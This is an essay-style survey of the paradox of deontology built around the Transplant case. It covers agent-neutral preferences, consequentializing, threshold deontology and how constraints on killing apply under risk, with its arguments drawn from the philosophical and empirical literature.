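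The case is still hard if the surgeon himself poisoned the five patients. He then has the same relation to all six people, that of killer to would-be victim, and the five can say that he owed them exactly what he owes the young man. He could reply that the five now have a claim to be rescued from what he did, while the young man has a claim that the surgeon not attack him. This reply is plausible, but it relies on the distinction between doing and allowing, which a utilitarian rejects. The surgeon's relation to the young man also doesn't explain what anyone else should think about the operation. It is unclear, for example, whether the nurse has any reason to hope that the surgeon refuses to operate if she isn't going to kill anybody herself.

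### Is it really a paradox?

The philosopher Ulrike Heuer doubts that the puzzle is strictly a paradox. She distinguishes killing to prevent killings from killing to prevent deaths. The usual trolley cases involve only killing to prevent deaths, since a runaway trolley cannot violate a restriction.

Heuer finds that restrictions on breaking promises are surprisingly easy to explain. If Joe makes a promise to Mark, he has a duty to Mark that he can't discharge by helping strangers keep promises to each other. The restriction on killing is harder to explain, because the surgeon and the young man may have had no earlier dealings, and because the natural explanation of the duty not to kill is that it preserves life. If that were the whole explanation, it would be hard to see why the surgeon may not kill one person to save more. Heuer concludes that the difficulty lies in the ethics of killing,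 not in the idea of a deontological restriction.

Tenenbaum also thinks the puzzle depends on a misunderstanding of deontological rules. On the kind of deontology he defends, "Do not kill" applies to acts. It does not mean "Do not bring about a state of affairs in which you kill somebody". People who read it that way will naturally ask why a state in which they kill is so much worse than one in which others do, but they never have to make that comparison if they take the rule to be about acts.

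These arguments show that a deontologist doesn't contradict himself by refusing to minimise violations, but he still needs a reason to accept the rule. Tenenbaum lists several candidates, including Kant's universal law and the demands that people are entitled to make on one another. A critic may also ask what people should want, rather than what the surgeon should do. Bruns (2021) distinguishes interpretations of the puzzle that focus on an agent's concerns, goals, preferences and values. A deontologist who denies that rights are goals has not yet said which outcome anyone should prefer.

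### What should a bystander hope for?

Suppose the nurse knows what the surgeon is considering but cannot influence him. In *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018), Kieran Setiya argued that she should hope he refuses. He thought that, in general, when you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want other people to do so either. The surgeon and the nurse should therefore both prefer that the five murders happen than that he kills the young man. This preference is agent-neutral because each of them can state it without mentioning themselves.

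Tom Dougherty had already stated the constraint in a similar way. Philosophy News' *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* reproduces a version in which each agent should ensure "that no one kills to prevent more killings by others". This covers one kind of killing, no matter who commits it. The surgeon would add a killing of that kind by operating, while the poisoners kill for other reasons.

In *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), Chappell agreed with Setiya that common sense supports an agent-neutral preference here. He later based an objection to deontology on this preference, which he set out in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) and developed in *Preference and Prevention* (2022). The argument compares four outcomes, which in this version of Transplant are as follows.

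| Outcome | What the surgeon does | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Sends the young man home | The five patients |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills the young man for his organs, and the transplants work | The young man |
| Failed Prevention | Kills the young man for his organs, but the transplants fail | All six |
| Six Killings | Kills the young man for fun | All six |

A deontologist who agrees with Setiya prefers Five Killings over One Killing to Prevent Five. Chappell accepts this for the sake of argument and adds three claims.

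- One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention. The surgeon does the same thing in both, but in Failed Prevention five more people die. "Vastly" means by more than the difference that one ordinary murder makes.
- Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings. The same people die, and it can't be worse for the surgeon to kill in the hope of saving others than to kill for fun.
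- Five Killings is not vastly preferable to Six Killings, because they differ by only one ordinary murder.

These claims are inconsistent with the deontologist's preference. One Killing to Prevent Five has to be worse than Five Killings, and Failed Prevention has to be no worse than Six Killings. Five Killings and Six Killings differ by only one murder, so One Killing to Prevent Five and Failed Prevention must differ in badness by less than one murder, even though Failed Prevention involves five more. If the surgeon has already killed the young man, the nurse would have to think it relatively unimportant whether the transplants save anyone. Chappell considers this disrespectful to the five and says it undermines the seriousness about killing that was supposed to justify the constraint.

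Setiya explained his preference by saying that once someone will be killed unless another person wrongly kills to save him, "the damage has been done". On this view, One Killing to Prevent Five starts out as badly as Five Killings and then gets worse. Chappell replies that if the damage is done when the poisoners act, saving the patients would accomplish little, which is hard to believe.

### The step that deontologists can deny

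A deontologist can avoid this problem by rejecting the link between what the surgeon should do and what others should prefer. The nurse may then hope that the surgeon operates while thinking it would be wrong for him to do so. Chappell calls this "quiet" deontology, in contrast to "robust" deontology, which holds that everyone should want people to respect constraints. One commenter on *The Cost of Constraints* took the quiet position by separating how much wrongdoing a situation contains from how bad it is. If the surgeon operates, six people act wrongly instead of five, but the outcome is better because only one person dies.

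Chappell answers that if everyone ought to want the surgeon to kill, it is hard to see why the surgeon should care that killing is wrong. In a post that Philosophy News republished, he compares the quiet deontologist to a dieter looking at a chocolate cake. The dieter may feel drawn to the cake, but if he thinks eating it is better, all things considered, he must think the diet less important. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the dieter has only his own interests to consider, while the surgeon has a duty to the young man. A journalist may be glad that an official broke a promise of secrecy and still believe the official should have kept it.

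According to Chappell's *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, nearly every deontologist who commented on his paper chose the quiet view, and one journal rejected the paper as "uninteresting" because the editors thought all contemporary deontologists already held it. Chappell names Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon as exceptions. He argues that the quiet view has odd practical consequences. In one example, a robot will push a man in front of a trolley to save five people if most onlookers who vote tell it to. One onlooker is a utilitarian and the others are quiet deontologists. The deontologists may refuse to vote for the push, but they want it to happen, so they should abstain and let the utilitarian decide. For the same reason, Chappell thinks quiet deontologists should stop opposing consequentialist public policies.

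A quiet deontologist could answer that killing people for the greater good rarely turns out well outside thought experiments, so he has reason to discourage it in public. But this is also the utilitarian's reason, and it doesn't depend on what the surgeon owes the young man.

In *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, Chappell (2026) goes further and argues that either consequentialism is true or morality is something to lament. He asks us to imagine reading a story without yet knowing whether the agent killed one person or let five die. He claims that a decent person would hope to learn that the agent killed the one, provided that no graver harm followed. Chappell concludes that people with benevolent motives have reason to coordinate to bring about such killings, even if the norms against them are correct. A deontologist can accept the hope but reject the coordination, because helping to arrange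 for surgeons to kill patients is also an act, and the patients have rights against the people who arrange it.

Robust deontologists have fewer options. They could say that killing someone as a means is so bad that Failed Prevention is much worse than Six Killings. This would let the five extra deaths matter, but it implies that a surgeon who kills in a failed attempt to save people makes the world worse than one who kills for pleasure. A more promising reply denies that all four outcomes belong in a single ranking. Before the surgeon decides, the nurse can hope that he respects the young man. Once the young man is dead, it is too late to hope for that, and she can hope as strongly as anyone that the transplants work. Chappell would object that the nurse's preferences should be consistent at both times. The deontologist would need to explain why preferences about how people treat each other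 may depend on which choices are still open.

### Ranking outcomes from the surgeon's position

Some consequentialists respond by building the constraint into their own theory. "Consequentializing" a moral theory means constructing a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts, by changing what counts as good or bad. The usual method counts an act as part of its own outcome. The outcome of operating then includes the fact that the surgeon has killed someone, as well as one person's death and five people's survival. If the killing is bad enough, operating no longer has the best outcome.

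The badness usually has to be relative to the agent. Nathan Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, explains why with a case from Mark Schroeder. Hans, Franz and Jens can each kill one person to stop the other two from killing. To forbid Hans to kill, a consequentialist must say that it is better for Franz and Jens to kill than for Hans to kill alone. It is also better for Hans to kill alone than for Hans and Franz both to kill, since an extra killing makes things worse. So it is better for Franz and Jens to kill than for Hans and Franz to. But the same reasoning about Jens implies that it is better for Hans and Franz to kill than for Franz and Jens to. A single ranking cannot include both claims. The contradiction disappears if each man has his own ranking, on which his own killing is especially bad. Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, likewise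 concludes that a value-based account of such restrictions needs agent-relative value.

Many philosophers find it hard to understand what "better relative to Hans" means. It can't mean "better for Hans", because a theory that told everyone to do what was best for himself would be a form of egoism. Portmore interprets it in terms of what Hans ought to prefer. Nathan Howard tries to avoid relative value. He points out that consequentialists who use expected value already evaluate outcomes as the agent conceives of them. Lois Lane, who does not know that Clark Kent is Superman, should telephone Superman rather than Clark in an emergency, although the same man would come either way. Similarly, Hans thinks of one killing as "I kill" and of others as "someone else kills", and a theory could treat the first-person outcome as worse without giving Hans his own scale of value. Howard's approach removes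 the contradiction, but does not explain why thinking of a killing as one's own should make it worse.

### Portmore's defence and Muñoz's objection

Portmore calls his version Kantsequentialism. It starts from the Kantian idea that persons are ends in themselves to whom we owe respect. From this he derives a duty to adopt the end of not treating anyone merely as a means, and gives this end general priority over reducing the number of murders. The surgeon should therefore prefer to send the young man home, and he should do so because he should prefer it. Portmore says this answers the complaint about clean hands, because the surgeon's preference ultimately comes from the young man's status.

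Portmore also thinks the theory is simpler than Nozick's. A believer in side constraints still has to explain why we should save a life when no constraint is involved, and why we should regret breaking a trivial promise to save one. Both explanations require ends that we ought to have. Portmore argues that once we know these ends and how important each one is, we can explain the verdicts about killing and promising without side constraints. He can also accept the principle that made constraints look paradoxical to Scheffler, that people should choose the act that best achieves their ends, because the surgeon achieves his most important end by refusing.

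Portmore's theory may also handle some borderline cases better than a side constraint does. Suppose Lupe said at a party that she would vote for a certain candidate, but there may be no fact about whether she was sober enough to make a promise. If there is a side constraint on breaking promises, there may also be no fact about whether she acts wrongly by voting for someone else. Portmore's theory can give her the goal of making it definitely true that she has broken no promise, and she can weigh that goal against electing a better candidate.

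Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, objects that this strategy undermines the reason for being a consequentialist. People find consequentialism compelling because it seems that producing the best outcome can't be wrong. Muñoz argues that this idea is compelling only if acting is nothing but producing outcomes. He suspects that many consequentializers find the same idea less compelling for beliefs, though he grants that some people may accept it there too. Muñoz thinks that if a despot offered you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, it would not follow that you should, because beliefs are supposed to fit the facts. Acts might also be responses to facts, such as a promise or a right, in which case an act could be wrong even if it produced the best outcome.

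Muñoz then argues that consequentializers cannot keep the idea that acts only produce outcomes. He imagines a villain who can make people disappear at will. In one case, five people are about to disappear, and the villain saves them by making a sixth disappear. In the other, all six are about to disappear, and he saves five and lets the sixth go. What happens afterwards is the same in both cases. If acts differed only in the outcomes they aim at, these would be the same act, but a consequentializer wants to say that the killing in the first case is worse. To explain why, the consequentializer has to mention the villain's situation, in which the sixth person was under no threat. The consequentializer has then admitted that acts respond to situations, and has no obvious reason to deny that the sixth person's right can count directly against the killing.

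This seems to be a serious objection to consequentializers who rely on the slogan that it is never wrong to do what is best. It is a weaker objection to Portmore's appeal to simplicity, which would still support his theory if the slogan had no independent force. But Portmore also defends his theory by saying that we act in order to make the world go a certain way, and Muñoz's argument weakens that defence.

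### Do the theories still differ?

The answer depends partly on how one defines consequentialism. Chappell's *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) discusses Setiya's definition, which combines two claims. The first is that people should perform an act whose consequences they should prefer to all the others. The second is that the consequences they should prefer do not depend on who they are. A consequentialist by this definition can still forbid the operation if they agree with Setiya about what bystanders should want. Chappell thinks the definition is both too strong and too weak. Portmore's theory conflicts with the second claim, since it implies that the surgeon and the nurse should have different preferences. Chappell still calls it consequentialist because it explains what people should do by ranking their options, though he admits that the label is not very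 important.

Whatever Setiya and Portmore call themselves, they disagree with utilitarians about whether the surgeon should operate. Portmore and Nozick agree that he should not, but disagree about why. Nozick thinks the young man's right rules out the operation before the surgeon compares any outcomes, while Portmore thinks it affects how the surgeon should compare them. Portmore concedes that it is unclear whether the right or the good comes first in his theory, because he uses a duty of respect to decide which outcomes the surgeon should prefer.

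The disagreement can still affect what the surgeon does. Portmore rejects Kant's claim that a person's worth is beyond comparison with anything else, and treats the aim of not using the young man as very important but not infinitely so. The surgeon must therefore weigh this aim against the patients' lives, and Portmore thinks the surgeon should kill the young man if enough people would otherwise be murdered.

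## Is there a number of lives that makes the killing permissible?

Many deontologists agree with Portmore that some number of lives would be enough to justify the killing. They accept threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, on which a constraint holds only until enough is at stake. Absolutists think the killing is wrong whatever the stakes.

Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares Transplant with a case in which absolutism is much harder to accept. Nuclear devices are about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston. Janik can stop them only with a detonator that somebody has placed inside an innocent bystander, and removing it will kill the bystander. An absolutist forbids both killings, while a threshold deontologist can forbid the surgeon to kill one person to save five patients and still permit Janik to kill one to save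 millions.

### The case for refusing at any number

Absolutists can appeal to the reasons other deontologists give for the constraint. If the surgeon must not operate because the young man's body is not there for other people to use, it is hard to see how a sixth patient, or a millionth, could change that. The same goes for Kant's claim that a person has a dignity for which nothing is an equivalent. Absolutists also don't have to say at what number of lives these reasons stop ruling out the killing.

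The drawback is that Janik must let the cities be destroyed. Some absolutists avoid this by distinguishing two senses of "absolute". In the weaker sense, an absolute duty binds us in every situation. In the stronger sense, it also outweighs every duty that conflicts with it. If the duty not to kill is absolute only in the weaker sense, Janik can't fulfil both that duty and his duty to rescue millions, and the duty to rescue may be more stringent. If so, he should kill the bystander as the least terrible option, but he still wrongs the bystander and must make what amends he can.

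Absolutists can also answer Scheffler's charge that it is irrational to object to violations and then refuse to minimise them. Their ideal is that nobody violates the constraint, and a surgeon who kills to prevent five murders violates it himself. They can want fewer murders as long as nobody has to commit one to achieve this. This position is consistent, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that preventing enough murders, say a million, must matter more than the surgeon's compliance.

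Johnson argues that respect for persons requires us to acknowledge the people our choices affect as well as leave them alone, and that acknowledging them means letting them play a real part in our deliberation. She thinks Janik's claim to have taken the victims into account is in some way insincere if no number of deaths could change his decision. An absolutist might reply that Janik takes them into account by searching desperately for another way to save them and by grieving if he fails. Johnson would say that they still make no difference to whether he kills. Her argument supports having a threshold, but a person could acknowledge the victims in her sense and set it at five or at five million. She keeps it high by appealing to the distinction between doing and allowing.

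### Two ways to set the threshold

Let *K* be the number of people the agent kills and *S* the number he saves by killing them. A threshold deontologist could adopt either of these rules.

- Fixed threshold: the killing is permissible if and only if *S* ≥ *T*.
- Ratio: the killing is permissible if and only if *S* ≥ *k* × *K*.

Thomas Nagel gave the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil large enough to justify killing one. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, reads this as a ratio of about 50 to 1. If *T* and *k* are both 50, both rules permit killing one person only if this saves at least fifty, but they diverge when the agent kills more than one.

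| People killed | People saved | Fixed threshold (*T* = 50) | Ratio (*k* = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 1 | 50 | permitted | permitted |
| 10 | 50 | permitted | forbidden |
| 10 | 499 | permitted | forbidden |
| 10 | 500 | permitted | permitted |
| 49 | 50 | permitted | forbidden |

The fixed threshold has a strange result for hospitals. It forbids ten surgeons, each with five dying patients, from each killing one healthy person to save them. But it allows a director to combine the ten operations into a single plan that kills ten people and saves fifty. The ratio forbids the killings in both cases, since each death still saves only five lives.

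The ratio has a similar problem when the benefits are uneven. Suppose that killing one person would save 98 lives and killing a second would save only two more. Together, the two killings would save a hundred people, which meets the ratio of fifty to one, but the second killing alone would fall far short. A defender of the ratio should therefore require each additional killing to save at least fifty more people.

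Many threshold deontologists also want the threshold to depend on which constraint is broken. Cook quotes Samantha Brennan's remark that much less must be at stake to justify punching someone on the nose than to justify killing him. Brennan also requires each person who benefits to have some minimum amount at stake, so no number of minor headaches could help to justify a killing, and at least one of them to have as much at stake as the victim. Cook objects that on this view saving a million people's thumbs could not justify removing one person's arm, but the thumbs might count if somebody else's arm were also in danger. In Transplant everyone's life is at stake, so the five patients meet both of Brennan's conditions, and the only dispute is whether five lives are enough.

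### Why that number and not another?

Anthony Ellis pressed this question in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992). In his example, terrorists threaten to kill their hostages unless you murder somebody. Ellis calls murdering one person to save one hostage Act 1, murdering one to save two Act 2, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is permissible. Ellis argues that this view seems to commit its defender to four claims that can't all be true.

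1. There is some number at which the wrong act becomes right.
2. Nobody can specify that number except arbitrarily.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

A utilitarian has no such difficulty, because if all the lives are equally good, killing one person is right if it saves two. The threshold deontologist has to compare the wrongness of killing, which is supposed not to depend on consequences, with the badness of letting people die. Ellis thinks these considerations have no common measure. We can argue sensibly about when a driver may break the speed limit to get a patient to hospital, because both the limit and the journey are meant to protect life. We have no similar way to judge how many deaths equal the wrong of a murder.

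Some deontologists answer that a wise person can judge each case without a formula. Ellis calls this "bluff and rhetoric" unless there are facts such a person could use to decide. Others say there is a correct number but we don't know it. Ellis grants that someone could sensibly believe this about when a foetus becomes a person, since there might be facts about personhood that we don't understand. But it is hard to imagine what else we could learn about 27 deaths that would show why 27 is the right number.

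The most popular answer is that the boundary is vague. There is no exact point at which red becomes orange, yet some things are clearly red and others clearly orange. Ellis accepts that the killing might gradually become less seriously wrong until it is permissible. But he points out that if we need an exact boundary between red and orange, we can choose an arbitrary point within a non-arbitrary range. For murder, he thinks a range of 50 to 60 lives would be as arbitrary as the number 56.

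Cook nevertheless defends a range. With his illustrative figures, the surgeon must refuse if fewer than 50 people need saving, may choose if there are between 50 and 100, and must kill if there are more than 100. Cook would find the limits by studying what people in a particular culture believe. The range begins where, on average, they become unsure whether to keep the constraint, and ends where they become sure they should break it. He thinks these limits are not arbitrary, because moderate deontology is meant to systematise common-sense morality.

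Ellis had already rejected this kind of solution, because a person must be able to criticise the morality of his own group. He thought that if everyone agreed on 50 and nobody could say why, their agreement would be an "utterly bizarre mystery". Cook replies that people can revise their judgements after reflection and argument, and that the threshold would then move. This lets the surgeon criticise his neighbours, but if their average judgement makes a threshold correct, it is unclear what they could have got wrong. Cook also accepts that thresholds may differ between cultures, so whether a surgeon may kill the young man could depend on the country he is in. He also excludes the answers of absolutists and consequentialists as contrary to common sense, which removes part of the disagreement before anyone calculates the average.

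Johnson explains why there should be a threshold and why it should be high, but she doesn't give a number. She leaves that to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. This is a reasonable answer to someone who asks for a reason to believe in thresholds at all. But Ellis wants a reason to place the threshold in one range rather than another, and he would say that she hasn't given one.

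Ellis's own solution is to model this part of morality on the law. Legislators facing such cases would use the law's purpose to find a reasonable range and then pick a point within it. Nobody complains that a speed limit could have been slightly higher. But Ellis recognises that this means giving up the view that murder is wrong simply by its nature, an idea that attracted many people to deontology.

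### One more patient

Suppose the threshold is 50 and the surgeon has 49 dying patients. He must send the young man home. If an ambulance then brings in a 50th dying patient, the surgeon may kill the young man, although the needs of the young man and the first 49 patients have not changed.

A range softens this change, because the new patient makes the killing optional instead of compulsory. The change is also softer if wrongness comes in degrees, since killing for 49 people is then only slightly worse than killing for 50. But the change is still drastic for the young man, because he has a right to refuse when his death would save 49 people and no such right when it would save 50.

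Cook discusses several cases that the legal philosopher Larry Alexander devised to show how strange such changes can be. In all of them, police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake. In one case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs, and the police torture his innocent mother to make him talk. He reveals where one hostage is. Now only 99 are in danger, so it seems the police have to stop, having tortured a woman to save one person.

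Cook replies that they should continue. The torture is justified because the whole process will save 100 people, and this remains true after the first rescue. If the terrorist was always going to stop talking after fifty rescues, the torture was never justified. This seems right if the police know from the start how things will go. It also means that they may torture someone to save the 99 remaining hostages, while another police force that had only 99 hostages to save from the start may not. Cook has to say that what the police have already done explains the difference.

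In another case there are only 99 hostages. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, which raises the number to 100 and lets them torture the mother. Everyone survives, and the man is better off than if they had left him where he was, because the explosion might have injured him there. Cook argues that the police still acted wrongly, because they used him as a means to using somebody else, and stakes that barely justify one infringement can't justify two. For the same reason, a surgeon with 49 patients could not infect a fiftieth. Cook also agrees with Alexander that people can't create a threshold by voluntarily putting themselves in danger.

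In the last case, there are again 100 hostages, but the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister because they aren't sure that torturing one will be enough. Alexander assumes that 100 lives justify torturing one person but not two, and asks whether the police violated the rights of both siblings or only one, and if only one, whose. Under a fixed threshold there is no puzzle, since 100 lives would justify torturing both. A defender of the ratio could say that the police wronged both siblings by carrying out a plan that saving 100 lives did not justify, even though a different plan would have wronged at most one of them.

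### Do people become expendable?

These cases support a more general charge by Alexander, whose *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) describes the threshold as the point where consequentialist principles override deontological ones. Johnson quotes his complaint that people whose sacrifice could save others then become "expendable resources". The young man apparently becomes available for other people's use only once the threshold is reached.

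Cook answers that the constraint never disappears. Killing the young man to save a million people would be right all things considered, but it would still be wrong in one respect, and the surgeon should regret it and make amends. By contrast, a surgeon who refuses to kill for five patients does them no wrong, so he has nothing to apologise for. Cook thinks this asymmetry shows that the theory is still deontological above the threshold, whereas Saul Smilansky had argued that it was a mixture of two theories.

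Johnson uses Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which means acting against it, and violating it, which means doing so impermissibly. In another version of her example, Janik kills one person to save 10,001. She compares him with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who saves 10,000 lives by giving away a million dollars she will hardly miss. Both save a net 10,000 lives, and Johnson supposes that both are required to act. Claudia can be proud and delighted, but if Janik felt the same way, we would worry about his character. We expect him to hesitate, mourn the man he killed, and perhaps find some way to honour his memory.

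Johnson calls the emotion Janik should feel "tragic-remorse", a term she takes from Stephen de Wijze. A lorry driver who blamelessly runs over a child may feel a special regret because he was the one driving. Janik's remorse should be stronger, since he chose to kill. But it should differ from the remorse of someone who has done wrong, because Janik did what he had to do. Unlike Cook, Johnson denies that the act is wrong, though both hold that the agent may owe reparation afterwards.

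A constraint can therefore be outweighed and still leave something owed to the victim. This distinguishes the young man from a hospital's spare equipment, since nobody owes equipment an apology or has to mourn it. This reply doesn't fully answer Alexander, who could say that the surgeon has used the young man as a resource and then felt terrible about it. In Transplant the victim is dead, so any reparation has to go to his family or his memory. The reply works best against the claim that he becomes *merely* a resource, but it doesn't explain why his refusal should protect him when his death would save 49 patients and not when it would save 50.

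### What do people judge?

John Mikhail found in a 2007 article that 92 per cent of a diverse group of subjects thought it wrong to perform the transplant in the original case, while 90 per cent thought it permissible to divert the trolley in Switch (cited in Nye 2014, *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*).

The largest cross-cultural study did not include Transplant. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people through a popular website between June 2017 and March 2019. Participants saw Switch, Footbridge and Thomson's loop case in random order, in one of ten languages, and chose what a man in the picture should do. Averaged across countries, 81 per cent favoured sacrificing one person in Switch, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in Footbridge. Support followed this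 order in every country, but its level varied a good deal and was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones.

Awad and colleagues relied on volunteers and estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. This may help explain why half of the volunteers would push the man in Footbridge, although the researchers cite other recent data in which 45 to 60 per cent of people born after 1990 accepted such sacrifices. The evidence supports the shared order better than the exact percentages.

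All these cases set one life against five, so someone who thinks killing one is permissible only to save at least six would give the same answers as an absolutist. The psychologist Arseny Ryazanov and three colleagues varied the numbers. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes an experiment about Harry, who can save people from a terrorist attack only through a plan that will kill bystanders. Each participant read one version and rated, from −5 to 5, how confident they were that Harry should or should not carry out the plan. Most of those asked about killing 99 people to save 100 were confident that he should not. Participants were about evenly split on killing one to save two, and most of those asked about killing one to save 100 were confident that he should.

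In a second study, Harry's choices were to kill one and save two, kill ten and save twenty, or kill a hundred and save two hundred. The average answers were nearly identical, even though the number saved and the difference between the numbers saved and killed both rose a hundredfold. This suggests that people respond to the ratio. Nelkin and colleagues think this is also the rational response, because killing a hundred people to save two hundred seems equivalent to exchanging one life for two a hundred times.

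They take these results as evidence that people reason like threshold deontologists. A population of only strict utilitarians and absolutists would give about the same average answer in every version, because neither group cares about the ratio of people saved to people killed as long as more are saved. So at least some participants must have been responding to the ratio. But participants often doubt outcomes they are told are certain. A utilitarian who gave Harry's plan a 95 per cent chance of success would refuse to kill 99 people to save 100, since he would expect to save only 95. He would still kill one to save two, however, so mild doubts can't explain why people were split on that case.

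Other experiments varied the risks. When a rocket would save five people, participants were about equally willing to launch it whether it was certain to kill one person or had a 1 per cent chance of killing a hundred. They cared more about whether the rescue was certain. They generally favoured sacrificing four people to save five for sure, but opposed sacrificing four for a 1 per cent chance of saving 500. To save two people, they would raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0 to 25 per cent, but not from 75 to 100 per cent. Asked to choose between killing one bystander for certain and a 25 per cent chance of killing four, they preferred to spread the risk, even though people who considered only one of these plans had rated them almost equally.

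A pattern in people's answers doesn't show that they have a principle in mind. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) used a large online survey to investigate how far moral judgements depend on conscious reasoning from principles. Support for turning the trolley also doesn't show that people are utilitarians in that case. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* (Sheskin and Baumard, 2016) suggests that moral judgements are generally non-utilitarian, even where they look most utilitarian.

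Surveys can test claims about which moral judgments are common, but they can't show that those judgments are right. Nye points out that some theory will fit any set of intuitions, including a racist's. He also argues that Switch and Transplant don't differ in any morally relevant way, because eleven changes that obviously don't matter turn one into the other. If he is right, about nine in ten people are mistaken about one of the two cases, and surveys can't show which one.

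The findings are a bigger problem for Cook, because he wants to locate the threshold by asking people. If people are already divided when Harry can save two lives by killing one, Cook's method might put the start of the range near two, yet he holds that a theory with low thresholds hardly counts as deontology. Mikhail's subjects, however, overwhelmingly said that a surgeon may not kill one person to save five. The studies used different people and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people may not apply a single threshold to all killings. The threshold may depend on how the victim dies and what he is used for.

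## What does a constraint on killing say when death is only a risk?

In Transplant, the young man is certain to die if the surgeon operates. Outside thought experiments, few acts are certain to kill. Driving to the shops for chocolate carries a small risk of killing a cyclist, and giving an anaesthetic carries a small risk of killing the patient. A utilitarian can compare expected values, but a deontologist who thinks we must not kill has to decide how that rule applies to an act that will probably kill nobody.

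### Setting a cut-off

The problem is hardest for absolutists. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three rules they might adopt. A ban on every act with any chance of killing an innocent person would forbid almost everything, since the chance is hardly ever exactly zero, especially if unforeseeable harms to distant people count. A ban only on acts that are certain to kill would almost never apply, because hardly anything is completely certain. The third rule sets a cut-off. An absolutist might say, for example, that an act with more than a 5 per cent chance of killing an innocent person is wrong whatever good it would do, and that below 5 per cent the agent may weigh the consequences.

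The best-known objection to cut-offs comes from *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006). Tarsney retells its example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a sniper shoots him. The sniper believes she ought to kill a murderer to save his victims, but must never kill an innocent person. She can't tell whether the skiers are murderers or just haven't noticed the danger.

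Suppose each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Each shot's risk is under the 5 per cent cut-off, so she ought to shoot the first skier and she ought to shoot the second. But if she shoots both, the chance that she kills at least one innocent person is 7.84 per cent (1 − 0.96 × 0.96), which is over the cut-off, so she must not shoot both. A stricter cut-off has the same problem. If it were 1 per cent, two risks of 0.9 per cent would add up to about 1.8 per cent.

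Huemer applies the argument to criminal courts. Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If every conviction had a 4 per cent chance of error, a court that convicted a hundred people would have about a 98 per cent chance of punishing at least one innocent person, even though each verdict was within the limit. An absolutist might respond by forbidding only intentional harm to the innocent, since people seem to know their own intentions. Huemer doubts that they know them for certain. The narrower rule also wouldn't resolve the sniper's case, because she intends to shoot the skiers and is unsure only whether they are innocent.

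Tarsney replies that a deontologist should judge one choice at a time. Deontologists already forbid a person to tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, so they don't add up a person's wrongs across different choices. So the sniper may fire both shots, and the 7.84 per cent figure is irrelevant. Smith and Jackson then suppose that she can hit both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney says that she still makes two choices, because she could have shot either man alone. But if she can only shoot both or neither, she makes one choice with a 7.84 per cent risk, and must let all twenty people die. It is very hard to believe that she may kill both men with one bullet only if she could also have killed them separately.

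Tarsney admits this, but argues that any absolutist who permits some risk must accept something equally strange. It seems permissible to take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If so, a thousand people may each take such a risk, with different potential victims. One person should then be able to take the same thousand risks over a lifetime, or all at once by pressing a master button. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 99.996 per cent, and the expected number of deaths is ten. Pressing a button that is certain to kill exactly ten innocent people and save 10,000 hardly seems worse, but an absolutist forbids it. The absolutist has to reject one of these steps, and Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step from a thousand separate choices to a single choice.

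A cut-off also needs a justification, and Tarsney draws one from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. One option "stochastically dominates" another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of merit and more likely to reach some level. Suppose a man may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but would rather go to a match. If keeping a promise ranks above everything else and breaking one ranks below everything else, helping her dominates going to the match when there is at least a 50 per cent chance that he promised. This gives absolutists a cut-off that isn't arbitrary, but it is far too lax for killing. A judge shouldn't sentence someone who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats 50 per cent as a minimum and leaves room for other principles that require more caution, so he does not explain why the limit for killing should be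 5 per cent.

### Weighting reasons by probability

A deontologist who isn't an absolutist can do without a cut-off. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* keeps two ideas from standard decision theory. The agent ranks the possible outcomes of an act by how strongly her moral reasons support the act in each case, and she weights those reasons by their probability. Her reasons can be agent-relative, so her reason not to kill may be much stronger than her reason to prevent killings by others. Lazar's *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility* contrasts starting from reasons with starting from verdicts about which acts would be permissible if we knew all the facts.

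Suppose, for example, that the reason not to kill an innocent person is as strong as the reason to save twenty lives. The surgeon must refuse to operate on the young man, because 20 outweighs 5. But someone driving five dying patients to hospital may go fast if this has a 4 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, since the risk counts for only 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. Driving fast becomes wrong when the risk exceeds 25 per cent. The sniper's conflict also disappears, because each shot has 0.8 against it and ten lives in its favour, and the pair has 1.6 against and twenty lives in favour.

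Lazar's further objection to ignoring risks below a cut-off is that the size of a risk depends on how we describe it. If a firefighter may ignore any risk below 1 per cent, he could divide a 10 per cent chance of dangerous winds into chances of particular speeds and directions, each below 1 per cent, and ignore them all.

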